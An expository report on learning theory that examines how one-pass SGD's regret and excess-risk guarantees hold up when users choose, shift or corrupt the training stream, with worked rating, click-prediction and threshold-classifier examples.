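# Does one-pass SGD keep its guarantees when users choose the training data?

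## What one-pass SGD guarantees, and which step of the proof needs a fixed source

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a machine-learning model on examples by adjusting the model's numbers, called parameters. At each step, SGD takes one example, computes a small change to the parameters that would have improved the model's performance on it, and makes that change. SGD is the standard training method in the field, and large neural networks are trained with some variant of it. One-pass SGD uses each example for a single step and then discards it. The stream is the sequence of examples in the order the model receives them.

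If the training examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, one-pass SGD produces a model that comes close to the best one available, at a known rate. Statisticians call this assumption i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), and this report calls it a fixed source. A product that keeps learning from its users has no fixed source, because the users decide what data arrives. How much of the theory still holds depends on where the proof uses the assumption, and the first half of the standard proof does not use it.

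### Losses, gradients and steps

The loss ℓ(w; z) measures how badly a model with parameters w does on an example z. The risk F(w) is the expected loss on a fresh example from the population that the model's owner cares about. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which a classifier's loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its risk is its probability of error. The owner wants low risk but cannot compute F, having only examples from an unknown distribution. The natural measure of success is the excess risk, which is the model's risk minus the lowest risk that any allowed model achieves.

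A very small example will do for most of what follows. A website asks visitors to rate a new layout with a number z between −1 and 1, and its owner wants a single estimate w, also in [−1, 1], of the average opinion. The loss is (w − z)²/2. If the ratings have mean μ and variance σ², the risk works out as

F(w) = (w − μ)²/2 + σ²/2.

The best estimate is w = μ, and any other estimate w has excess risk (w − μ)²/2. The σ²/2 term in the risk comes from disagreement among visitors, so no estimate can remove it.

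The gradient g of the loss is its derivative with respect to the parameters. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the other way:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ.

Here η is the step size, also called the learning rate. If a step leaves the set of allowed models, the algorithm moves to the nearest allowed one. In the rating example, the gradient is w − z, and a step size of 0.01 moves the estimate one hundredth of the way towards the latest rating.

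SGD goes back to *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951), which shows how to find the level x at which the expected response M(x) of an experiment equals a target α, when each trial yields only a noisy response y. The method shifts the level by aₙ(α − yₙ) after trial n, with aₙ shrinking like 1/n, and the paper proves that the level converges to the right one. SGD is the special case in which the response is the gradient on one example and the target is zero. The paper already assumes a fixed source, since responses follow a distribution H(y | x) that may depend on the chosen level but does not change from trial to trial. In its worked example, which estimates a quantile from yes-or-no responses, the hidden thresholds are independent draws from one distribution.

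One more definition. A loss is convex if it lies on or above each of its tangents, so that for any two models w and u

ℓ(u) ≥ ℓ(w) + g·(u − w).

The squared loss above and the usual losses for linear and logistic regression are convex. Neural network losses are not, and the guarantees for them are weaker, as a later section on poisoned training texts explains. The inequality can be rearranged as ℓ(w) − ℓ(u) ≤ g·(w − u), so the gradient at w gives an upper limit on how much better u could have done. The next argument uses no other fact about the loss. McMahan (2014), in *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning*, credits this use of convexity to a 2003 paper by Martin Zinkevich.

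### Part one: a regret bound for any stream

Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, studied a decision-maker who must commit to a choice before seeing what it costs, like a farm that plants before it knows the price of the crop. At each step t the learner has a model wₜ, then a convex loss ℓₜ arrives, and the learner pays ℓₜ(wₜ). Regret is the learner's total loss on the stream minus that of the best single model u chosen in hindsight for the same stream:

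Regret = Σ ℓₜ(wₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(u).

Writers in this field use "adversary" to mean whatever produces the stream of losses. McMahan notes that the adversary "need not be malicious."

Now let D be the diameter of the set of allowed models (a convex set, so that it has no dents or holes), and let G be the greatest length that a gradient can have. Fix any model u and follow the squared distance between the current model and u. One gradient step changes it as follows:

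‖wₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − u‖² − 2η gₜ·(wₜ − u) + η²G².

This comes from multiplying out the square. Returning to the allowed set can only shorten the distance to a point inside it, hence the inequality sign. By convexity gₜ·(wₜ − u) is at least ℓₜ(wₜ) − ℓₜ(u), so

ℓₜ(wₜ) − ℓₜ(u) ≤ (‖wₜ − u‖² − ‖wₜ₊₁ − u‖²)/(2η) + ηG²/2.

In words, whenever the learner does worse than u, it must either move closer to u or stay within a small allowance of ηG²/2. It cannot go on moving closer forever. Adding up the inequality over T steps makes the distances cancel in pairs, apart from the first and the last, and leaves

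Regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

Reducing the step size η increases the D² term and decreases the G² term. Setting η = D/(G√T) makes the two terms equal, so the regret is at most DG√T.

This completes part one, which Orabona (2019) gives in nearly this form in *Online Learning*. The argument uses no probability, so the bound holds for each individual stream rather than on average. The losses may come from a distribution, a changing crowd or an adversary, and the bound holds even if someone picks the next example after looking at the current model. Orabona opens with a guessing game much like the rating example, in which the player can keep regret low against an opponent who chooses each number after hearing the guess.

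For the ratings, D = 2 (from −1 to 1) and G = 2 (the largest possible gap between estimate and rating). With T = 10,000 ratings, the step size is 0.01 and the regret is at most 400, or 0.04 per rating. This formula requires knowing T in advance, which is hard for a product with no end date. Using a step size of D/(G√t) at step t avoids this and, by Orabona's general bound, increases the regret bound by at most a factor of 1.5.

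Not every sensible learner has this property. Orabona gives a stream of linear losses on [−1, 1] for which refitting the model to all past data at every step fails badly. The slopes are −0.5, then 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. The best fit to the past jumps from one end of the interval to the other, which small steps would prevent, and it is wrong every time. Its total loss is about T, while a learner that stayed at zero would have had zero loss.

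Low regret also doesn't guarantee low loss. Suppose the ratings alternate between 1 and −1. The best fixed estimate is 0, which has a loss of 1/2 on each rating and 5,000 in total, and the bound allows the learner a total loss of up to 5,400. The learner does about as well as any fixed estimate could, but its predictions are still poor. Regret also covers only examples that have already arrived, while the owner of a model wants to know how it will do on the next visitor.

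### Part two: from regret to risk

Online-to-batch conversion turns a regret bound into an excess-risk bound when the source is fixed. Let ℓₜ(w) = ℓ(w; zₜ), where the examples z₁, z₂, … are all drawn independently from the distribution of the owner's population.

The current model wₜ depends only on the examples before step t. Hold those fixed. Then wₜ is a fixed model, zₜ is still a fresh draw, and the expected value of ℓ(wₜ; zₜ) is by definition F(wₜ). Averaging over the earlier examples gives

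E[ℓ(wₜ; zₜ)] = E[F(wₜ)].

So the loss that the learner pays on arrival is an unbiased measurement of the current model's risk. For a fixed comparator u the expected loss is F(u) at every step. Taking expectations in the regret bound therefore gives

E[Σ F(wₜ)] − T·F(u) ≤ DG√T.

Divide by T. Because F is convex, the risk of the averaged model w̄ = (w₁ + … + w_T)/T is no higher than the average of the risks. With the lowest-risk model as u, the result is

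E[F(w̄)] − F(u) ≤ DG/√T.

For the ratings, this is 4/100 = 0.04. If 60% of visitors answer 1 and 40% answer −1, the mean is 0.2 and the lowest achievable risk is 0.48, so the expected risk is at most 0.52.

The fixed source entered at two places.

1. Independence. The current model must be independent of the next example. Otherwise zₜ is not a fresh draw once the past is fixed, and the loss on it no longer measures F(wₜ).
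2. One shared risk. Every example must have the same risk function F behind it, and that F must be the one the owner cares about. If example t comes from a source with its own risk Fₜ, the argument yields only a bound on Σ Fₜ(wₜ) − Σ Fₜ(u). That compares a sequence of models with u, each on its own day. There is no longer one function F at which to evaluate the average.

Part one of the proof can hold while the limit on excess risk fails. Suppose a stream has 5,000 ratings of 1 followed by 5,000 ratings of −1. The ratings don't react to the model, so independence holds. The estimate starts at 0 with step size 0.01, climbs to 1 and stays there until the switch, then needs a few hundred ratings to reach −1. Its total loss is about 126, against 5,000 for the best fixed number, so the regret is about −4,874 and part one holds easily. But the averaged model is about 0.01, and for visitors who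 now all answer −1 its excess risk is about 0.51, some thirteen times the limit of 0.04. The last model in the sequence would have been an excellent choice here, but the proof gives no reason to pick it over the others.

Instead of averaging the T models, one can pick one of them uniformly at random. Its expected excess risk equals the expected regret divided by T, a classical result that Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues (2026) restate in *Adaptive Weighted Averaging*. Both methods give early models as much weight as later ones, which have trained on more data, and this seems wasteful. Bhaskara and colleagues construct weights that never do worse than uniform ones and sometimes do better, provided that the noisy measurements of the models' quality are independent of each other. They also prove that no rule improves on uniform choice across all cases when a measurement can depend on earlier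 ones.

The bound so far limits the excess risk averaged over many possible runs, but an owner has only one run. Orabona also proves a bound that holds with high probability for a single run. It has an extra term, which also shrinks like 1/√T. For the ratings, the excess risk is at most about 0.15 with 95% probability, compared with the bound of 0.04 on the average. The proof uses independence and the shared risk in the same places as before.

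Designing a method to withstand any stream does not worsen its rate when the source is fixed. Orabona points out that, for convex losses with bounded gradients, no method can beat the order 1/√T even with a fixed source.

### A faster rate for curved losses

The 0.04 is still a very loose figure for estimating a mean, because the general bound ignores the shape of the loss. A loss is λ-strongly convex if it lies above a parabola at each point and not merely above a tangent:

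ℓ(u) ≥ ℓ(w) + g·(u − w) + (λ/2)‖u − w‖².

With step sizes 1/(λt), the extra term cancels the distances that the shrinking steps would otherwise leave in the bound, so the regret is at most G²(1 + ln T)/(2λ), again for any stream. The rating loss has λ = 1, so the regret bound falls from 400 to about 20. With a fixed source, the same conversion bounds the excess risk by about 0.002. Orabona shows that giving later models more weight removes the logarithm and leaves excess risk of order 1/T, the best possible rate for strongly convex losses.

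We can check this by hand for the ratings. With step size 1/t, the estimate after each step is the mean of all ratings so far. Its expected excess risk after T ratings is σ²/(2T), which is at most 0.00005 for T = 10,000.

The faster rate depends more heavily on a fixed source, an assumption that can fail when users choose the training data. By the end of the stream, a new rating moves this estimate by only a ten-thousandth of the gap between them, whereas the constant step size moved it by a hundredth. On the stream that switches from 1 to −1 halfway, the running mean ends at 0, with an excess risk of 0.5 for the current visitors, while the model under the constant step size reaches −1 well before the end. The regret bound of 20 still holds.

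### Why one pass matters

Independence holds in one-pass training because the model has not been trained on an example before that example's update. On a second pass, the model already depends on the example, so its loss on that example can understate its risk. For instance, after the first step of the running mean, the estimate equals the first rating, so its loss on that rating is zero. If visitors answer 1 or −1 with equal odds, the estimate's risk is 1.

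How much harm this does in practice varies. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved a worst case. With n examples and a step size of order 1/√n, one pass achieves the optimal excess risk of order 1/√n, but a second pass over the same data with the same step size can leave an excess risk that does not shrink as n grows. Their construction uses a loss with kinks and a model with more parameters than examples. After the first pass, the parameters can encode the whole training set, and the kinks then steer later steps towards a model that fits those examples but generalises poorly. This cannot happen during the first pass, because no step can depend on examples that have yet to arrive.

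The same paper also shows that a one-pass model can have near-optimal risk even though its average loss on its own training examples exceeds the best achievable by a constant. The one-pass guarantee therefore can't be explained in the usual way, by saying that the model fits the sample and the sample resembles the population. Only the conversion argument explains it, and that argument depends on measuring the loss on each example when it arrives, before the model trains on it.

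Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, covered several passes by bounding how much the trained model changes when one training example is replaced. For smooth convex losses, the change is small as long as the sum of the step sizes is not too large, and a model that barely depends on any one example cannot do much better on the training set than on new data. Later work has tried to sharpen this result. *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension* (2026) criticizes such worst-case bounds because they discard all information about the data distribution, and directly addresses the correlation between the model and the examples it has already used.

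Repeating data can even help. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that in linear regression the excess risk of one-pass SGD includes a factor equal to the problem's condition number, the ratio between its steepest and flattest curvature, which can be arbitrarily large. Training for many passes with a suitable step-size schedule removes that factor. So more passes don't always hurt performance, even though the simple proof covers only the first. None of this covers a stream written by users, because the stability argument allows examples to be reused but still assumes they are independent draws from one distribution.

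One pass over a stored dataset is equivalent to sampling afresh from a fixed population if the observations are independent draws and their order does not depend on what they contain. *Beyond Optimal Rates in Stochastic Optimization* (2026) includes such a pass over a public dataset of 581,012 observations, in batches of 256, which gives 2,269 steps before the data run out. Shuffling the dataset can guarantee that the order does not depend on the content, but nobody shuffles the examples when a product learns from live traffic.

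### Four ways in which users break the conversion

Such a product may well use each interaction once and then discard it. No example is then repeated, but that doesn't make the examples independent of the model or identically distributed. Part one of the proof still holds as long as the losses stay convex and the gradients bounded. Part two can fail in several ways, which often occur together.

- Users choose the examples. A visitor who sees the current estimate and then decides whether to rate, or what to send, ties the next example to the current model, and independence is gone. Even without looking at the model, people who volunteer ratings may differ from the population that the owner has in mind, and then the shared risk is the wrong one.
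- Users change over time. Last year's ratings and this year's have different means, so there is a different Fₜ at different points of the stream, as in the switch from 1 to −1.
- Users lie. If an attacker writes a share ε of the stream, the conversion at best bounds the excess risk on a mixture of honest and false ratings, a population that nobody cares about. An attacker who watches the model destroys independence as well.
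- Users react to the model. If publishing the estimate shifts the opinions it is meant to estimate, each w brings about its own distribution of ratings. The risk function then moves whenever the model does, and "the best model" may mean the best for today's ratings or the best once everybody has responded to it.

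## A click predictor trained on whatever users do

When someone searches on Google, an auction determines which ads appear, in what order, and what advertisers pay for a click. One input to the auction is an estimate, for each candidate ad, of the probability that this person will click on it. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the system that made these estimates, which is one-pass SGD with refinements, trained on users' clicks. The lead author also wrote the 2014 survey of regret methods mentioned earlier, and the system's design comes directly from that literature. The engineers write that their models "do not assume IID data (so convergence is not even well defined)," which means the clicks need not come from a fixed source.

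### One update per example

The model is a logistic regression. A vector x describes the query and the ad through features such as the words in the ad or the user's country. There are billions of possible features, but only a few hundred are non-zero in a typical example. The model has one coefficient per feature and predicts a click with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)).

Then the user clicks (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0). The loss is −ln p after a click and −ln(1 − p) otherwise, and its gradient is (p − y)x. If the model gave an ad a 2% chance of a click, the gradient is −0.98x after a click and 0.02x after a non-click. At a given step size, one click therefore moves the coefficients 49 times as far as one non-click, and in the opposite direction.

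This loss is convex in w, and its gradient is never longer than x, so it meets the conditions for the regret bound in part one of the earlier proof. That bound holds even when the data don't come from a fixed source.

The production algorithm, FTRL-Proximal, looks different from gradient descent. After t examples it chooses the model that minimises

(g₁ + … + gₜ)·w + ½ Σ σₛ‖w − wₛ‖² + λ₁‖w‖₁,

where the weights σₛ come from the step sizes and the last term penalises the absolute values of the coefficients. Without that penalty, the formula produces exactly the same sequence of models as gradient descent. With it, many coefficients become exactly zero, which saves memory when Google copies the model to its data centres. McMahan and colleagues compared this with plain gradient descent that ignores a feature until it has appeared often enough. At equal accuracy, the simpler method needed more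 than three times as many non-zero coefficients.

Each coefficient also has its own step size. If one model estimated the bias of ten coins and each example were a flip of one coin, a shared step size that shrank with every flip would soon be too small for a coin that had rarely been flipped. An individual step size shrinks only as evidence about its own coin accumulates. On Google's data, a model with individual step sizes ranked an unclicked example above a clicked one 11.2% less often, and the engineers consider a 1% improvement large.

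At this scale, the general bound DG√T can guide design but is too loose to use as a number. Nearly all coefficients lie between −2 and 2. If a billion of them could take any value in that range, D would be about 126,000. With 300 active features of value 1 in each example, G is about 17. After 100 billion examples, the bound allows an average regret of about 7 per example, while a model that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.69. The bound is informative only when the predictor is compared with models that have few or small coefficients.

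### Scoring each example before learning from it

The system has to compute a prediction before it can compute a gradient, so the engineers save that prediction and score it. They call this progressive validation. Each example serves first as a test case and then as a training case, so they don't need to set any data aside.

The sum of these scores is the first term of the regret, Σ ℓₜ(wₜ). If the data come from a fixed source, the average score is an unbiased estimate of the average risk of the models produced during training. If the source changes, the average still measures how well the system predicted the users who came. This is close to what the owner of an ad auction wants, because the next hour's searches come mostly from the same kind of traffic as the last hour's.

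McMahan and colleagues put little trust in the absolute value of the average loss. If half of all ads get a click, a model that predicts the click rate perfectly still has an average loss of 0.69, whereas at a 2% click rate its loss is about 0.10. Click rates differ between countries and over the course of a day, so the average loss can change while the model stays equally good. They therefore compare model variants only on the same examples. The difference between two variants' losses then equals the difference between their regrets, because the loss of the best fixed model cancels.

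An average can still hide poor predictions for one group. Suppose nine in ten visitors to the rating website answer 1 and one in ten answers −1. The best single estimate is 0.8, and a learner that uses it throughout has zero regret, but its excess risk for the minority is 1.62. For this reason, McMahan and colleagues built a tool that breaks the scores down by country, topic and page layout. According to *On the Factory Floor* (2022), which describes a later Google click model, ordinary training removes the bias of the predictions in aggregate but often leaves a bias on individual examples, and ad pricing depends on individual examples.

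Clicks also come only from ads that the auction displayed, and the auction selects ads partly based on the model's own predictions. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback loop rules out theoretical guarantees for their calibration step, which corrects predictions that are systematically too high or too low. The same problem is worse when users react to the model.

### Regret of order √T on every stream

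Zinkevich proved in 2003 that gradient descent with step size 1/√t has regret of at most

D²√T/2 + (√T − ½)G²

on every stream of convex losses with bounded gradients. For 10,000 ratings that is 598, somewhat more than the 400 from the tuned constant step size.

Like the bound in the previous section, this one holds even against an adaptive adversary, who chooses each example after seeing how the learner has behaved. An adaptive adversary has no advantage here over an oblivious one, who fixes the stream beforehand. Gradient descent involves no randomness, so anyone who knows its starting point and step sizes can work out how it will respond to any stream and choose the worst one before training begins.

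For general convex losses, no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T, as an example with a fair coin shows. Let the allowed models be the numbers w from −1 to 1, and let the loss at each step be w if the coin lands heads and −w if it lands tails. The learner must choose w before the toss, so its expected loss is zero whatever it chooses. The best model in hindsight is −1 if there were more heads and 1 if there were more tails, and its total loss is below zero by the difference between the two counts. After T tosses this difference averages about 0.8√T. With T = 10,000, every learner therefore has an expected regret of about 80, while gradient descent guarantees at most 200.

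A fair coin is a fixed source, so for general convex losses, independent draws can already produce the slowest rate that an adversary can force. Letting users control the stream therefore increases the worst-case regret by at most a constant factor. For strongly convex losses, like the squared loss in the rating example, regret of order ln T is possible on any stream, as the previous section explained.

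Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009), in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*, looked at what the hardest streams have in common. They proved that the worst-case regret of the best possible learner equals the value of a game in which the adversary moves first. The adversary announces a random process for the whole stream. At every step the learner knows the distribution of the next example, given the past, and plays the best response to it. The value of the game is

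max E[ Σ min_w E(ℓ(w; zₜ) | past) − min_u Σ ℓ(u; zₜ) ],

where the maximum runs over all random processes. The learner in this game knows everything except how the random draws will come out. It still has regret, because the model chosen in hindsight can fit the accidents of the sample.

An adversary who moves the source around can lower the learner's regret. In an example by Abernethy and colleagues, the loss is |z − w| and the example at step t is uniform on the interval from (t − 1)/T to t/T. With T = 10,000, the informed learner always plays the midpoint and has a total loss of about 0.25. The best fixed number, 1/2, has a total loss of about 2,500. Moving the source raises the fixed number's loss far more than the learner's, so the regret is about −2,500.

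### A campaign that sends only +1

So the rate still holds when users control the stream, but it applies to regret rather than excess risk. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a group of enthusiasts floods the rating website, all of them answer 1, and nobody else responds.

The estimate starts at 0 and moves one hundredth of the way to 1 at each step. Before rating t its distance from 1 is 0.99^(t−1), so its total loss is

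½(1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) ≈ 25.

The best fixed estimate in hindsight is 1, which has no loss. The regret is therefore about 25, or 0.0025 per rating over 10,000 ratings, well below the guaranteed limit of 400.

Now suppose the owner cares only about people whose true value is −1. For them, the excess risk of an estimate w is (w + 1)²/2.

| Ratings received | Estimate | Loss on the next rating | Excess risk for the silent population |
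|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.067 | 1.33 |
| 500 | 0.993 | 0.00002 | 1.99 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | practically 0 | 2.00 |

The excess risk approaches 2, the largest value that any allowed estimate can have. Training has roughly quadrupled the excess risk, even though the model's score on arriving examples improved at every step. Averaging the models hardly helps, since the average estimate is 0.99 and has an excess risk of 1.98. If the examples had come from a fixed source matching the owner's population, the conversion would have limited the expected excess risk to 0.04.

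Progressive validation would not catch this, since it scores only people who respond. Breaking the scores down by group wouldn't either, because the silent group has no scores.

To correct for missing people, the owner has to know how they went missing. Google's system throws away much of its own data. It keeps every query on which someone clicked an ad but only a fraction r of the others, and it multiplies the loss on the unclicked queries it keeps by 1/r. In expectation this restores the loss on the full traffic, because Google chose r and made it greater than zero. When users select themselves, the owner doesn't know each user's probability of responding, and no weight can correct for people whose probability is zero.

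### When users choose a distribution each round

Real users rarely all send the same number. A more general description has them choose a distribution 𝒟ₜ at each step, from which one example zₜ follows at random. They may base 𝒟ₜ on everything that happened before, including the current model. Let Fₜ(w) be the expected loss of w on an example from 𝒟ₜ. As in the conversion argument, the expected loss on arrival is the current model's risk, which is now Fₜ(wₜ). The regret bound then yields, for every model u fixed in advance,

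E[Σ Fₜ(wₜ)]/T ≤ E[Σ Fₜ(u)]/T + DG/√T.

One-pass SGD keeps only part of its original guarantee. On average over the stream, the learner still does nearly as well as any fixed model on the distributions that users chose.

For the ratings, let μₜ be the mean of 𝒟ₜ. Disagreement among visitors adds the same amount to both sides of the inequality, so it cancels, leaving a bound on the average of (wₜ − μₜ)²/2. Suppose the mean is 0.6 on weekdays and −0.1 at weekends, with equal traffic every day. The best fixed estimate is 0.4, and its average excess risk, relative to using each day's own mean, is 0.05. Over 10,000 ratings, the learner's average excess risk is at most 0.09.

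This argument needs less convexity than part one did. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimistic Online Mirror Descent for Bridging Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization* that only the expected losses Fₜ must be convex, because the noise averages out before convexity is used. But if someone chooses u after seeing the random draws, they can fit it to the noise, and then the individual losses must be convex as well.

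### Why averaging the models no longer works

With a fixed source, the owner could average the models and get a single one with low risk. Convexity still gives, for the visitors of any particular day s,

Fₛ(w̄) ≤ (1/T) Σ Fₛ(wₜ).

The right-hand side depends on how every model in the sequence would do with the visitors of day s. But each model was tested only on its own day's visitors, and the regret bound covers only those pairings. This makes no difference when all the Fₜ are the same function. Otherwise, Monday's model may be terrible for Tuesday's visitors, and these tests would not reveal it.

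A lenient owner might settle for low risk on the mixture of everybody who came. With squared loss and a constant step size, the averaged model achieves this because it ends up close to the mean of all ratings. With the absolute loss |w − z|, it can fail to do so. For example, if 6,000 ratings of 1 are followed by 4,000 ratings of −1, then G = 1 and the tuned step size is 0.02. The estimate reaches 1 after 50 steps, and after the switch it needs 100 steps to reach −1. Its total loss is about 127, while the best fixed estimate, 1, has a total loss of 8,000, so the regret is about −7,900. Yet the averaged model is about 0.21, and its risk on the mixture is 0.96, against 0.80 for the best fixed estimate. The excess of 0.16 is eight times the limit of 0.02 that the conversion would give with a fixed source.

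Dependence between examples can produce the same effect even when the overall mix of users never changes. *The Generalization Ability of Online Algorithms for Dependent Data* (2011) contains a construction in which the expected regret goes to minus infinity although every fixed predictor has an expected loss of zero. To see how this can happen, suppose the loss is −z·w, where z is 1 or −1 with equal long-run frequency but repeats its previous value nine times out of ten. A learner that sets w to the last value of z has an expected loss of −0.8 per step, or about −8,000 over 10,000 steps, while every fixed model has an expected loss of zero. The learner does well because it changes its model at the right moments, which a single model taken from the sequence cannot do.

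The same paper also shows that if the dependence between examples fades with time, so that examples far apart are nearly independent, online learners that change their model slowly produce models with low risk. SGD with small steps is such a learner. But the dependence may not fade here, because users may not forget and organisers can keep a campaign going indefinitely.

A risk bound for a changing source has to include the mismatch between the stream and the target population. *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series* (2018) gives bounds that measure this mismatch with a term called the discrepancy. Roughly, it is the largest amount by which any allowed model's risk on the target can exceed its average risk on the stream. In the campaign above, an estimate w has a risk of (w + 1)²/2 for the silent population and (w − 1)²/2 on the stream. The gap is 2w, so the discrepancy is 2,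 which accounts for all of the excess risk. More data from the campaign would not reduce it. The discrepancy can often be estimated from data, but that requires some data that resemble the target, and the silent population left none.

### Between random and adversarial streams

Most streams are neither independent draws from a fixed distribution nor adversarial. In *Between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization*, Sachs, van Erven and colleagues (2022) studied the game in which users choose a distribution each round. They derived regret bounds that depend on two sums describing the users' behaviour.

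- The noise N adds up, over all rounds, the variance of the gradient within the round.
- The change V adds up the squared difference between each round's expected gradient and the previous round's, taken at the model where this difference is largest.

For the ratings, N is the sum of the variances and V is the sum of (μₜ − μₜ₋₁)², apart from a starting term of at most 4. V is just the starting term if the source is fixed, and N is zero if the stream is fully adversarial, with one chosen example per round.

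The algorithms in this work are not plain SGD. They are "optimistic", which means that they guess the next gradient before it arrives. In the version by Chen and colleagues, the learner takes a normal gradient step and then a second, provisional step with the same gradient, on the bet that the next one will look similar. The bet can go wrong through noise, through a change in the users, or because the learner itself has moved to a place with a different gradient. If the expected losses are smooth, meaning that their gradients change by at most L times the distance moved, the learner's own movement causes only a small error. The regret analysis contains a negative term that cancels it. What remains is

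E[Regret] ≤ 5√2·D√N + 5D√V + 5√10·D²L + (5√5/2)·DG.

Only N and V can grow with the length of the stream. Sachs and colleagues obtained a bound of the same order and proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on this dependence by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The table applies the formula to four streams of 10,000 ratings.

| Stream | N | V | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
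| Campaign that sends only 1 | 0 | 4 | 106 |
| Steady drift from 1 to −1 | 0 | 4.0004 | 106 |
| Fair coin, 1 or −1 | 10,000 | 1 | 1,510 |
| Strict alternation of 1 and −1 | 0 | 40,000 | 2,086 |

The constants are large, and for the last two streams the plain bound of 400 is better. But after a million ratings the plain bound has grown to 4,000, while the bound for the campaign is still 106. Slow drift barely raises the bound because V sums the squares of the changes, so ten thousand tiny moves add far less to it than one jump.

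The campaign is therefore among the easiest streams on this scale, because it has no noise and doesn't change after the start. But the excess risk also reached its maximum on this stream. Low N and V mean that users are predictable, but they don't measure whether those users represent anyone else.

The same caution applies to a corollary about corrupted data. Sachs and colleagues let an adversary add disturbances, whose gradients have total size at most C, to losses from a fixed source. The regret is then of order Dσ√T + D√(GC), where σ² is the variance of the gradients from the source. Someone who shifts 100 ratings by 2 each has C = 200 and adds a term of about 40. This term grows only with the square root of C, but the regret doesn't bound the damage for honest users because it compares the learner with the best model for the disturbed losses.

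Shuffling helps more. If the owner shuffles the dataset after users have written all of it, V stays below 8G² however long the single pass is, and the regret is almost as low as with independent draws from the same dataset. This doesn't apply to live traffic, which arrives in the users' own order.

Later work makes these guarantees easier to use. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues needs to know D, G and L in advance, and *Parameter-free Algorithms for the Stochastically Extended Adversarial Model* (2025) develops methods that don't need this knowledge. *Adaptivity and Universality* (2025) offers one algorithm for several kinds of curvature, so the owner doesn't need to know whether the losses are strongly convex. *Online Learning with Gradient-Variation Interval Regret* (2026) extends the bounds to every interval of the stream. This matters to an owner who checks the model every week, because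 regret can be low over a whole year even if one week is very bad.

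## A classifier facing a user who always picks the hardest example

The √T regret bound requires a convex loss. A model's owner often cares about how many yes-or-no decisions the model gets wrong, and that count is not convex in the parameters. With this loss, a user who chooses the examples can make a learner wrong every time, even on a problem that is very easy to learn from random examples.

The simplest classifier is a cut-off θ between 0 and 1, which outputs 1 if x ≥ θ and 0 otherwise. For example, a thermostat could learn when its user finds the room too warm. The temperature x runs from 0 to 1, and the right answer is 1 (too warm) at or above some preferred temperature. At each step the thermostat measures x and predicts the answer, and then the user gives the right one.

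Suppose first that the temperatures are independent uniform draws, and that the thermostat uses as its cut-off the lowest temperature the user has so far called too warm. It makes mistakes only on temperatures between the true cut-off and its own. After 1,000 examples, this gap averages about 1/1,000, and the thermostat has made about seven mistakes.

### The halving user

The user now picks the temperatures, starting with 0.5. If the thermostat outputs 1, the user says the correct output was 0. The true cut-off must then lie above 0.5, so the user tries 0.75 next. If the thermostat outputs 0 this time, the user says the correct output was 1. The cut-off must then lie between 0.5 and 0.75, so the user tries 0.625.

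A deterministic learner is wrong at every step. After T steps, an interval of width 2⁻ᵀ remains, and any cut-off inside it fits all the user's answers. The best model in hindsight therefore makes no mistakes, so the learner's regret is T.

Randomising the guesses only halves the number of mistakes. *Smoothed Online Learning for Prediction in Piecewise Affine Systems* (2023) gives a short proof. The user, who never looks at the model, tosses a coin for every step before training begins. The coin decides the right answer and therefore which half of the interval remains. Each answer is independent of everything the learner has seen, so any guess is wrong with probability one half, and the expected number of mistakes is T/2.

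The order of the examples does the harm. Take 1,000 temperatures with answers that fit some cut-off.

| Who decides the order | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| The user, step by step | 1,000, or 500 on average if the learner randomises |
| The user, after listing the temperatures without the answers | At most 9 |
| Chance | About 7 on average |
| The learner | At most 1 |

A list of 1,000 temperatures leaves only 1,001 ways to place the cut-off. A learner that follows the majority of the cut-offs still possible eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most nine mistakes. In a shuffled stream, the simple rule above errs only when a "too warm" temperature is lower than all previous "too warm" ones, which has probability 1/k for the k-th such temperature. A learner that picks the order can go from cold to warm and answer 0 until its first mistake, so it makes at most one mistake.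 More complicated classes can be nearly as easy when the learner picks the order. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) cites a result by Goldman and Sloan that two mistakes are enough for axis-parallel boxes.

### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

Two numbers tell us which classes of classifiers are learnable from random examples and which from chosen ones.

The VC dimension d of a class is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Cut-offs can give a single point either label, but no cut-off labels the lower of two points 1 and the higher one 0, so the class of cut-offs has VC dimension 1. For a fixed source, the best achievable regret is at most of order √(dT).

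The Littlestone dimension replaces the set of points with a tree. Each node holds an example, and its label decides which of two examples comes next. The class shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some classifier in the class assigns all the labels along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest full tree that the class shatters. Cut-offs shatter the halving tree at any depth, so their Littlestone dimension is infinite.

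Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that a class's Littlestone dimension is exactly the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case, as long as some classifier in the class fits the whole stream. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) explains both halves of the argument. The user can walk down a shattered tree and always take the branch that contradicts the learner. The learner keeps track of the classifiers that still fit. For each possible answer, it computes the Littlestone dimension of the classifiers that would remain, and it predicts the answer with the larger dimension, so every mistake lowers the dimension by at least one.

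A randomised learner can at best halve this number. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) gives the exact optimum for such learners, using a variant of the dimension based on the average depth of a tree's branches instead of the minimum depth.

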